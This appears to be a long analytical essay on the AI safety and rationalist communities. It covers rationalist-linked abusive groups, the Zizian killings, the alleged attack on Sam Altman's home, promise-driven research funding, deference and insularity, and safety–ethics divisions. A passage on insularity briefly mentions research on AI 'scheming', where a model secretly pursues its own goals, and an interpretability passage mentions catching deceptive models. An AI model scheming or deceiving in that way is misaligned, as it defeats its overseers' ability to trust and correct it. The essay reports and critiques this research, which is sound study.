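A warning of catastrophe sounds much the same whether or not the catastrophe is real, so people can't judge whether it is true by how apocalyptic it sounds. In the 1940s, physicists warned that a new weapon could destroy civilisation, that the danger was close, and that humanity would have to change its ways to survive. They were right about the weapon. In the 1990s, as CDAMM recounts, many people feared a "technological apocalypse" when the year 2000 arrived, because much software stored the year as two digits. Very little went wrong, partly because programmers had spent years fixing the software.

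The comparison with religion gives anyone excited by the case for transformative AI a reason to check it more carefully than they would a dull forecast. People have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, so the idea must appeal to them for reasons other than good evidence. But the check has to look at computers and the economy rather than at religious history.

Will Douglas Heaven made a related charge in *How AGI Became the Most Consequential Conspiracy Theory of Our Time* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), arguing that belief in AGI resembles a conspiracy theory. He wrote that the belief is flexible enough to survive disappointment, offers its holders a truth that others have yet to see, and promises rescue from present troubles. The point about flexibility is fair when a forecaster leaves AGI undefined, since such a vague prediction can never fail, but much less fair when a forecaster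 names particular tasks and a date. The rest of the comparison seems too loose to be helpful. Conspiracy theories usually concern a secret plot, whereas the AI laboratories have announced what they are trying to build, and anyone can test what they sell.

Both sides have failed such tests. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would have the processing power of a human brain and there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. The distinction was still clear in 2019. On the other side, Crockford summarises a 2017 argument by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, that an intelligence explosion is impossible because there is no such thing as general intelligence. AI was "hyperspecialised", she explained, and an algorithm that played Go could do only that. This was a reasonable description of Go programs, but one language model can now write software,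 translate and prove theorems. Chollet's claim about an explosion is separate and may still be right. Doctrines about the afterlife never face this kind of test. Since the 1950s, psychologists studying "failed prophecy" have asked whether believers change their minds when a forecast fails.

### Three groups that went wrong

Scholars of new religions often avoid the word "cult" because people mostly apply it to groups they dislike. Most definitions still share a few criteria: a leader controls the members, they have little contact with outsiders, and they would lose a lot by leaving. A group can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

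For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 investigation in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to troubled groups in or near the rationalist community, as well as others who remembered its early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. These ties probably made the answers franker than an outside reporter would have got, but the investigation less independent.

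By Brennan's count, the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some did no serious harm, but three did. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, took part of its philosophy from a role-playing game, and former members accuse its leader of sexual and psychological abuse. Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. The Zizians are a loose group of vegan, anarchist transhumanists whom the authorities have linked to six violent deaths.

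| | Controlling leader | Isolation | Costly exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lotus | Yes | The leader chose which followers would talk to a dissenter | Unclear, though one former member took a long time to trust people again |
| Leverage Research | No single one | Researchers lived, worked and dated together, and kept their research secret | Some felt helpless after leaving |
| Zizians | Disputed | Members cut off former friends | Unknown, as Brennan found no former members |
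| Wider rationalist community | No | Slight for most, greater in parts of the Bay Area | Low for readers, higher for people with a job, home and partner inside it |

Brennan's explanation starts with what the community promises. The Sequences imply that readers can learn an art of better thinking, use it to solve their problems, and join a small elite that will shape the future. Some readers arrive hoping for an authority who will remake their minds and give them a part in saving humanity, but they find ordinary people with a few useful habits. The promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, unemployed or close to homeless, and many were transgender people with little family support. Such people were easier to mistreat and had fewer places to go if they left.

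Vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation, since Brennan also describes a man who was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He too believed the future depended on him. His housemates helped him learn programming and become more stable, and he now works as a programmer and gives to charity.

Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed the damage done by abusive groups on the groups' beliefs, whereas academic accounts often treat beliefs as secondary to threats, lack of sleep and manipulation. Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", which means acting on everything that follows from a belief, and who have "agency", which means pursuing goals even by unusual methods. A person with both traits and a false theory can do more harm than someone who only holds the theory. Many rationalists also distrust conventional experts,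 and some defer instead to an unconventional one, whose work fewer people check for errors.

At Leverage, this happened in small steps. Its researchers diagrammed how a person's goals and beliefs were connected, and trained people to report what they "really" believed. Someone who was only briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them, and then end the relationship. When the theory proved incomplete, the researchers turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons" as a metaphor. Over time, many of them came to believe that the occult had real power over the subconscious, until even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries meant negotiating around someone's belief in magic. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

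The most convincing evidence in the investigation is a comparison of teams within Leverage. Teams with a practical goal, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal. Teams that spent up to ten hours at a time discussing one another's psychology tended to become the most abusive. Since the teams shared many of the same ideas, the difference suggests that their daily activities mattered a good deal. But people in distress may have chosen the psychological teams, so the conversations may not have caused all of the trouble.

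The size of the stakes in AI is part of the explanation. Someone who expects human extinction may find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, yet most people lack the skills for a job in AI safety. Some people in this position attach themselves to any project that might help, or spend years trying to repair their own minds so they can contribute. Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he recovered from depression, so almost any sacrifice for him seemed worthwhile.

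All of this rests on the memories of a few people Brennan chose, and former members may prefer to think that an idea misled them rather than a person. The evidence also includes no comparison with dysfunctional groups elsewhere. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways.

### Is the wider community a cult?

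The wider rationalist community does not meet the usual criteria for a cult. It has no leader with power over members. Yudkowsky is its most famous writer, but Brennan describes him as distant from efforts to organise the community and comfortable among people who disagree with him. Most of those who answered the 2023 LessWrong census had never attended a meetup, so they could leave by no longer visiting the site. Former members who call themselves "post-rationalists" often stay friends with those who remain. Effective altruists have paid prizes for the best criticisms of their own movement, which a cult would be unlikely to do.

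Members recognize one common warning sign of a cult, the feeling of never being good enough. A moral duty to do as much good as possible has no natural stopping point, and some effective altruists feel guilty when they do less than they could.

Still, insiders' answers to a checklist are weak evidence that a community is not a cult. Devout members of many strict churches would also say that they are free to ask questions and that people leave for bad reasons. Former members would provide better evidence, but the surveys mostly miss them. The answer also depends on where a member lives. A programmer in Ohio who reads LessWrong at lunch risks nothing by quitting. A researcher in Berkeley whose employer, landlord and partner are all rationalists would find it much harder to leave, even if nobody intended that. This pressure is real, but it is common in small professions and company towns, and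 it falls well short of the control that members of Black Lotus described.

Brennan thinks the community as a whole works remarkably well but keeps producing small groups that don't. Outsiders sometimes make these groups' problems worse. When other rationalists looked down on Leverage, its researchers had to defend their employer at parties, so they went to fewer parties and became more isolated. Brennan advises people to stay in touch with friends in such groups and talk to them about ordinary things.

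### The Zizians

The Zizians take their name from Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, whom the authorities describe as the group's apparent leader. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), an Associated Press report from February, recounts the six deaths. Emma Borhanian, a member, died in 2022 during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California. That December, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot dead in their Pennsylvania home town. Lind survived the 2022 attack but was killed in January 2025. Days later, a gunfight at a traffic stop in Vermont killed David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group.

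When the report appeared, seven members were in jail in three states and none had stood trial over the deaths. Prosecutors had charged two with the 2022 attack and a third, Maximilian Snyder, with Lind's murder. A fourth, Teresa Youngblut, had pleaded not guilty to murder in the Vermont case, in which the Department of Justice was seeking the death penalty. Nobody faced charges over the Zajkos' deaths. A landowner had found LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank living in trucks in the Maryland woods, and the three faced drug, gun and trespassing charges there. LaSota also faced a federal charge of possessing firearms as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years. The courts had scheduled LaSota's federal trial for May 2026 and the Maryland trial for June.

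Brennan blames the violence on the group's beliefs, in particular an obscure version of decision theory (the formal study of how to choose between actions) under which one should always escalate when threatened. The reasoning is that nobody gains by threatening a person who never gives in, so a reputation for fighting back should prevent threats. This works only if the other side can foresee the response and will back down because of it, which a police officer at a traffic stop is unlikely to do. Brennan notes that Snyder apparently had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog, so direct control by a leader would not explain what prosecutors accuse Snyder of. Brennan also admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, and the courts may yet reach different conclusions about who did what.

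The Zizians held radical views about AI, animals and gender. The four people outside the group who died were a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent. None of them was involved in building AI. If beliefs caused these deaths, the belief that AI may cause a catastrophe was probably not the main one, though it may have added to the members' sense that everything they did was momentous.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

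The attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a much closer connection to AI. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026), alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a gate. Nobody was hurt. Around 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. When police arrested him, he had kerosene, incendiary devices and a three-part document. It listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and one part discussed "our impending extinction". Its author also wrote about advocating that others kill.

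Moreno-Gama faces federal charges and eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Later that month, a judge refused bail after finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout and might have helped him, though this remained unproven. By July, the court had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, but he had not been tried or found guilty.

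The two sides disagree about his motive. Courthouse News reported that the district attorney saw no evidence of mental illness and described a man who understood what he believed his mission to be. His public defender said that he had been seeing a psychiatrist since February. She later said that he was in acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). She had also told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

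Campaign groups quickly distanced themselves, and PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, reports that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public chat server, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional war against thinking machines. Anyone can join the server, and 34 messages make him a participant but hardly a leading member. People in the AI world generally condemned the attack quickly, while many strangers on Reddit and Instagram made jokes or praised him.

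Some campaigners had used violent language before. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when podcast clips surfaced. According to Transformer, Sherman said in the clips that people should respond to the AI race by going to the laboratories and setting fire to them. He later said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down. There is no evidence that Moreno-Gama heard Sherman's remarks.

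### Does belief in catastrophe make people violent?

Almost everyone who believes that a few AI executives are about to cause the death of everyone on Earth rejects killing any of them, though it might seem justified to someone who counts only the consequences. Some think killing is wrong whatever the stakes, and others think violence would discredit their cause without stopping the laboratories.

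One attack, or even several, is weak evidence of how often the belief leads to violence. If attacks by believers occur independently and at a steady average rate, seeing exactly one in some period is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true average of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per period. Including the Zizians' crimes would narrow this range only if they had the same cause, which is doubtful.

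It is also easy to confuse two probabilities. Someone who attacks an AI executive because of AI will almost certainly hold strong views about it, so

P(strong belief | attack)

is close to 1. The probability that matters is the reverse,

P(attack | strong belief),

and this is tiny. If 50,000 people were convinced that AI would probably kill everyone, a purely illustrative figure, one attacker would be 0.002% of them.

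Even if a believer is very unlikely to become violent, the belief could still raise the probability. To find out, researchers would have to compare believers with similar people who don't share the belief, including people with psychosis, and nobody seems to have done so. They would also need to distinguish between a belief that turns peaceful people violent and one that only influences whom an already violent or psychotic person attacks. The second wouldn't change the total amount of violence but would still put AI executives in more danger. If the defence is right about Moreno-Gama's psychosis, his case is closer to the second.

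Transformer compares AI with climate change. Climate campaigners have told the public for decades that its survival is at stake, and their warnings have reached far more people than those about superintelligence. If such messages reliably radicalised people, one would expect attacks on oil executives, but there has been no wave of killings. This is fairly good evidence that catastrophic messages alone seldom lead people to kill.

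Transformer's comparison with the climate movement has limits. Climate change is gradual, and responsibility for it is spread over thousands of companies and billions of consumers. The most alarming AI forecasts involve a handful of laboratories with well-known leaders, and may leave only a few years to act. Someone might therefore imagine that one attack could change the outcome, which would be harder to believe about climate change. The comparison also rests on argument, without a count of attacks or threats in either movement.

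Transformer adds that political organising gives angry people a better alternative to murder. This is plausible, and is part of a wider debate over whether the safety field should build a mass movement. But Moreno-Gama had already found a peaceful campaign, and if the charges are true, that did not stop him. A chat server may be too loose a form of organisation to have much effect, because a member can stop sleeping or buy a can of kerosene without anyone there noticing.

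## How does a shared expectation hold a community together?

People who expect the same future can organise around it long before it arrives. They can divide the work, ask donors for money and tell newcomers what to study. The sociology of expectations studies how this happens, and how claims about a technology's future affect its present development. Few of these claims are official forecasts. Harro van Lente (2012) points out in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* that people in science and technology anticipate the future informally all the time.

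### From promise to requirement

Van Lente worked out the basic mechanism in his thesis, *Promising Technology* (1993). His central claim is that people convert promises into requirements. The thesis follows a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to build high-definition television.

The promise-requirement cycle begins when someone makes a broad promise that attracts researchers and funders. The funders want to know what they will get, so they and the researchers turn the promise into a list of specific things to deliver. When a milestone comes due, supporters compare the results with the promise and often tolerate a shortfall. The promoters then strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, and the cycle starts again. By then, a scientist who once said only that something might be possible may be obliged to do it.

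Shared expectations help people in three ways. They provide legitimacy, because a funder can justify paying for work that has no results yet. They give direction, because a researcher with twenty possible projects can drop those that do not lead towards the expected future. They also let people coordinate without giving each other instructions. For example, a student learns to test AI models for dangerous abilities because she expects laboratories to need testers, and a donor pays for her training because he expects students to apply.

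According to Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, a promise seems legitimate when it addresses a problem people already consider urgent, and credible when its maker has a good record and well-regarded allies. Promoters can also present progress as if it were a natural law, as people do with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). Resisting it then seems pointless, and the forecast may help to fulfil itself.

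Joly also notes that broad promises rarely face the tests that narrow ones do. A particular gene therapy can fail in a trial, but no single trial can refute the promise that biotechnology will transform medicine. Enough narrow failures can still damage the broad promise, as when disappointment with gene therapy led researchers and regulators to reconsider biotechnology as a whole. The expectation of transformative AI is protected in the same way, because a disappointing model counts against the company that released it but hardly at all against the claim that AI will eventually remake the economy.

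### The case of interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal workings to find out what it is computing. If researchers could read what a model is computing, they could catch it deceiving people even if its outward behaviour were perfect. People who fear a deceptive AI therefore see this problem as extremely urgent.

The promise of interpretability attracted a great deal of support. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 761, or 35%, were on interpretability, more than on any other subfield. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on the practical attractions: students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge "misguided" and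 attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them.

The broad hope of understanding what goes on inside a model became a specific requirement in April 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set his company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model through interpretability by 2027. Outsiders can check a goal like this, at least roughly, and staff have to work towards it. Late in 2025 a competitor, Google DeepMind, announced that it was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. Its decision affected particular lines of research, but the broad hope survived.

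None of this settles whether interpretability deserved the attention. If Hendrycks is right, it grew because influential people liked it, but it would also have grown if it were the best idea available. AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, suspects a third reason, that researchers prefer work that offers tangible, measurable and prestigious progress. This seems plausible, and the promise-requirement cycle would strengthen the preference, because funders can set milestones much more easily for a tool that finds features inside a network than for a theory of what makes an AI trustworthy, even if the theory matters more.

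### Four sites that sustain AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community. They attribute its persistence to four sites where members produce knowledge and recruit people at the same time.

People learn on online forums that AI may be dangerous, and career advisers explain which jobs might help. Forecasting turns this vague worry into a probability and a date, which make it easier to argue that the problem is urgent. Research papers turn the worry into technical problems that computer scientists can work on. Prize competitions pay outsiders to take up the community's questions, and the organisers decide what counts as a good answer.

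Ahmed and colleagues show how the sites reinforce one another by imagining a computer science student who wants to learn about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides to make a career of reducing the risk. A technology company then hires the student to build language models, and the student spends evenings reading safety papers that other members post. At every step the student meets more people who share the expectation and has more to lose by abandoning it.

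In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed says the research began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into an already close-knit community. Ahmed asked the co-authors why the work would matter if the community dissolved a year later. The community survived the loss of his fortune and grew.

Ahmed also describes people who took part without sharing the expectation. Some computer science professors accepted money from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to take a term off teaching, and saw it as just another grant. Others wore effective altruist merchandise but told Ahmed that they really liked the community and didn't agree with all the ideas. An expectation can therefore organise the work of many people who don't hold it, as long as it is held by those who choose the questions and fund the work.

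The four sites are not very unusual. Physicists also have career advisers, preprints and prizes, and physics is not considered an ideology because of them. AI safety differs more in how few people and donors support all four sites, and in how closely its research is tied to a moral conviction. The study is qualitative, so it can describe how someone might come to share the expectation but not how many people did so this way. It appeared in a journal issue on AI and power whose co-editor, Jenna Burrell, places herself roughly in the AI ethics community, so it is an outsider's account and not an especially sympathetic one.

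### AGI as an umbrella term

Joly observes that scientists and officials used "biotechnology" and "nanotechnology" as buzzwords to attract resources, and that each word came to cover many separate lines of research. "AGI" is used in much the same way. An investor may use it to mean software that can do most paid work, a cognitive scientist may mean a working theory of the mind, and a safety researcher may mean a system that could escape human control. All three can attend the same conference or support the same laboratory without deciding who is right, but a precise definition would probably drive one of them away.

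Umbrella terms can discourage investment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines two areas of nanotechnology, large-area electronics and drug delivery, in which open-ended promises strongly influenced policymakers but made companies reluctant to invest. Nobody had specified what customers would eventually want, so each company waited for another to move first. AI laboratories have largely avoided this problem, probably because they could sell chatbots and coding assistants while working towards AGI, without having to agree on what AGI would be.

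Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term "AGI" creates an "illusion of consensus", in which people think they share a goal because they share a name for it. They object to researchers, journalists and companies talking about AGI as if its meaning were settled. They don't object to contested terms in general, since arguing about what privacy and fairness mean lets people adapt these ideas to new circumstances.

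Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe five further traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute. Researchers treat the definition of AGI as a technical matter, although it depends on which abilities people value. Money or luck can make a goal popular without good reasons. Here they cite OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. Developers of general systems can keep putting off deciding what a system is for. Finally, a field with a single grand goal tends to exclude people from other disciplines and communities. They recommend specific goals, a variety of approaches, and a wider group of people to choose among them.

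The case against vague research claims is strong, but a field may still need an umbrella term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" if researchers need a unifying goal, but that leaves at least as much room for disagreement as AGI does. They also warn against putting everything into one approach, citing the decades in which most of the field neglected deep learning. But deep learning survived those decades partly because a small group kept expecting it to work, which suggests that a shared expectation can preserve an unpopular idea as well as crowd out alternatives.

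The ambiguity does the most harm when a decision depends on what "AGI" means. If a law took effect when a company "achieved AGI," vagueness that is otherwise tolerable would lead to a lawsuit.

### What members think, and what they think others think

If members can use the same word while holding different beliefs, they may also be wrong about what their colleagues believe. To test this, AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. To be eligible, researchers needed current grant funding, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. About 18% of the researchers helped lead an alignment organisation.

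The effective altruists and alignment researchers surveyed had similar personalities. Both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion), openness to new ideas, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. Effective altruists were also more agreeable than average, while alignment researchers were not. Neither group cared much about tradition. The effective altruists valued compassion more, and the researchers valued individual liberty more. More than 70% of respondents were very willing to wait for a larger reward, and fewer than 15% of either group had a strong taste for risk. People who led alignment organisations were unusually optimistic by temperament.

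A statistical model using only researchers' personality and values scores predicted their positions on various alignment questions better than chance. More than 60% of researchers favoured pausing or greatly slowing AI, and the best predictor of support was how much a person valued liberty. Some arguments over strategy may therefore persist because people have different values, even when they have read the same evidence.

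In the survey's most interesting questions, respondents gave their own view and then predicted the view of their community as a whole.

| Question | Group | Prediction | Actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How promising is work on AI risk and existential risk? (1 to 5) | Effective altruists | 4.43 | 3.84 |
| Should longtermist causes be the main focus? | Effective altruists | More than 40% agree | About 25% agree |
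| Will AGI arrive within five years? | Alignment researchers | Most expect it | Most do not |
| Are alignment work and progress in AI capabilities incompatible? | Alignment researchers | Mostly yes | Mostly no |

Effective altruists overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their community valued high intelligence above other qualities. They underestimated how much it valued hard work and getting on with people. Alignment researchers thought their colleagues were more pessimistic about making progress before AGI than those colleagues were.

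AE Studio compares these errors to the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others agree with them. The errors look more like pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most others hold another. One possible explanation is that members infer what the community thinks from what its donors fund. The causes that received the most funding resembled respondents' predictions more closely than their actual opinions. Another is that people with dramatic views may post more often.

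Alignment researchers predicted quite accurately how their colleagues would rank research directions, with evaluations and interpretability near the top and theoretical work near the bottom. They were less accurate about when their colleagues expected transformative AI, probably because people see what their colleagues work on every day but seldom ask about their timelines.

The result on AI risk is the weakest of the four in the table. The team behind the much larger EA Survey objected that AI risk was almost level with global poverty in its own sample, with animal welfare well behind both. Among more than 500 respondents who worked at effective altruist organisations, AI risk and biosecurity came first. AE Studio replied that it had asked which causes were promising, not which should receive more resources, and that it had sampled only active members.

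A more serious problem is that AE Studio excluded people who did technical alignment work from its effective altruist sample and gave them the other survey. This would lower the sample's rating of AI risk, so respondents may have been at least partly right when they predicted that the whole community would rate it higher than they did.

The finding on AGI timing does not have this weakness, since it compares alignment researchers' answers with their own predictions of how alignment researchers would answer. It still depends on volunteers from two websites, though, and the data are from 2024. The same people might well give earlier dates now.

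### Deference and double counting

Nobody has time to check every argument about AI, so members have to trust one another to some extent. A newcomer who does what experienced people recommend will often do better than one who starts from nothing. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* argues that organisations can steer people into useful jobs without taking them through the reasoning, but that in the long term a movement full of such people will find it harder to notice when changed circumstances have made the advice out of date.

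Deference can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose that an outsider thinks the odds of AGI by 2035 are even. A researcher then publishes a report containing evidence that would be twice as likely if AGI were coming by that date as if it were not. The outsider should now think the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. Four colleagues read the report, find no mistakes, and announce that they also believe 67%. If the outsider treats the five opinions as five separate pieces of evidence, the odds become

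2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1,

or about 97%. The right answer is still roughly 67%, because there is only one report. If two of the colleagues had each found new evidence of the same strength, the odds would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%.

Estimates can also converge when nobody has new evidence. Three forecasters might privately put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 30% and 80%. If they compare notes and each move halfway towards the average of 40%, their estimates become 25%, 35% and 60%. If they do this again, the estimates become 32.5%, 37.5% and 50%. The average is still 40%, but the range has shrunk from 70 percentage points to 17.5, and anyone who surveyed the group would think it had nearly reached a consensus.

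Each forecaster may have behaved sensibly, since an average of several independent guesses is usually more accurate than a typical single guess. But it is a mistake to treat their later agreement as new evidence. One way to avoid this is to ask people what they would think if they ignored everyone else's opinion. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 people in the field to answer as far as possible from their own model of the world, and found the field more divided than an outsider might suppose. Asking this way only partly solves the problem, since people who learned from the same sources may still give similar answers.

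Deference is riskier still when people misjudge the opinion they defer to. A student in 2024 who adopted the AGI timeline attributed to alignment researchers could have ended up expecting AGI sooner than most of those researchers did. By repeating that timeline in public, the student would have made the mistake more convincing to the next newcomer.

### The costs of insularity, and its defence

These errors are more likely in a small community whose members mostly talk to one another. In AE Studio's survey, some alignment researchers described their field as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders, and worried that it had no good way to correct its mistakes. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these free-text answers, so it is hard to tell how common these complaints were.

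Transformer describes how close the connections can be. The founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that tests the laboratories' models, came from those laboratories, and METR has also hired people from organisations that fund or recruit for effective altruism. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so even this criticism comes from inside the network. Researchers often share offices, friends and partners with the people who assess their work. Transformer's sources generally thought that everyone handled this in good faith, but these ties still create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

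Insularity may also affect what researchers find. A 2025 paper compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own, with attempts half a century ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers, who badly wanted the animals to talk, read too much into their gestures. The critics say that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the scheming papers, and that people who sincerely worry about rogue AI may likewise see it too readily. The critics themselves take the danger seriously and want better experiments because of it. Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of computer science, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established literature and rediscover existing methods.

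The main defence of insularity is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Trust also saves time, because a researcher can message someone they know but has to vet a stranger. Peer review in computer science is also poor, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT, so a careful discussion on LessWrong may well find more errors than a reviewer would.

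David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". People in the field had little choice but to build their own institutions, because universities would not take them seriously.

These are good reasons to publish quickly and work with friends, but they don't justify leaving the results unchecked by anyone else. Speed is also harder to justify for a claim that will influence policy for years than for a test of a model that will soon be obsolete. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes keeping the informal networks but requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and make their claims verifiable, so that strangers could check the results. The proposal would work best for experiments on public models, and much less well inside a laboratory. One former OpenAI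 researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks.

The field has become less closed in some respects. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that the field has responded to criticism by taking in technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems. The field also publishes more in academic venues than its reputation suggests. Of the papers counted in *Whose Safety?*, 97% appeared at machine learning or language processing conferences. However, the count leaves out work that exists only as forum posts, and many of the papers' authors may have little to do with the community around LessWrong.

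The gap with other disciplines is wider, since only about 1% of those papers study people. More than half of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey wanted their field to be more multidisciplinary, but they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about it. Some of the insularity may persist because people who would welcome outsiders assume their colleagues wouldn't.

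## Where do the communities divide, and how deeply?

The best-measured division is between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Both want to restrain the industry, but they mostly publish, raise money and lobby separately. People also disagree about how fast to build AI, and those who work in laboratories see its future differently from those in universities. Some of the most public disputes of 2026 have been among colleagues and competitors within the industry.

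### Safety against ethics

The ethics side's main complaint is that talk of extinction diverts limited talent, grants and public attention to a speculative catastrophe and away from people AI already harms, many of whom were badly off to begin with. Some people on the safety side reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build or test. Their better argument is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a company can repair a biased hiring system and compensate its victims.

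A legislator alarmed by one danger of AI may become more willing to regulate the others, so the distraction argument may be wrong to assume that attention is fixed. The complaint about vagueness applies equally to much safety research, where the goal is to align AI with "human values", while fairness researchers have many precise metrics.

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to check the matches. Only 9.5% of the papers had keywords from both lists.

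A co-authorship network linked any two researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. Homophily, the share of these links that join two people in the same camp, was 73.5% for safety researchers, 68.2% for ethics researchers and 83.1% overall.

It looks like a mistake for the overall figure to be higher than both of its parts, but it follows from how the links are counted. Imagine 591 links, of which 277 join two safety researchers, 214 join two ethics researchers and 100 cross between the camps. Then homophily is

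277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5% for safety,

214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2% for ethics, and

(277 + 214) / 591 = 83.1% overall.

Each co-authorship link between the two camps is counted in both camps' separate figures but only once in the overall figure. If people in these camps chose co-authors at random, about half of all links would stay inside a camp, so 83.1% looks like a strong preference for co-authors from one's own camp.

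Some of that preference comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller label authors by their papers, so co-authors, who share at least one paper, tend to get the same label. Someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. They tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random. But shuffling also removes the built-in resemblance between co-authors, so the test does not measure how much of the 83.1% is due to it.

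The headline figure also understates how much the two camps overlap. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists, 27% only safety keywords, and 22% only ethics keywords. The homophily figures fit a count with only two camps, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the nearer one. Still, keywords are a weak sign of allegiance, since a fairness researcher may use a term from the safety list without having met anyone in AI safety.

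Roytburg and Miller claim that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaboration between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When researchers are labelled safety or ethics at random, the figure is still 86.4%. Most short chains between any two groups in this network run through a few people with many co-authors, so the claim is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

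A better sign of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, against 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. This gap is real but not huge. The true separation could be wider, because the sample leaves out journals, preprints and forum posts, and much safety research appears only on forums.

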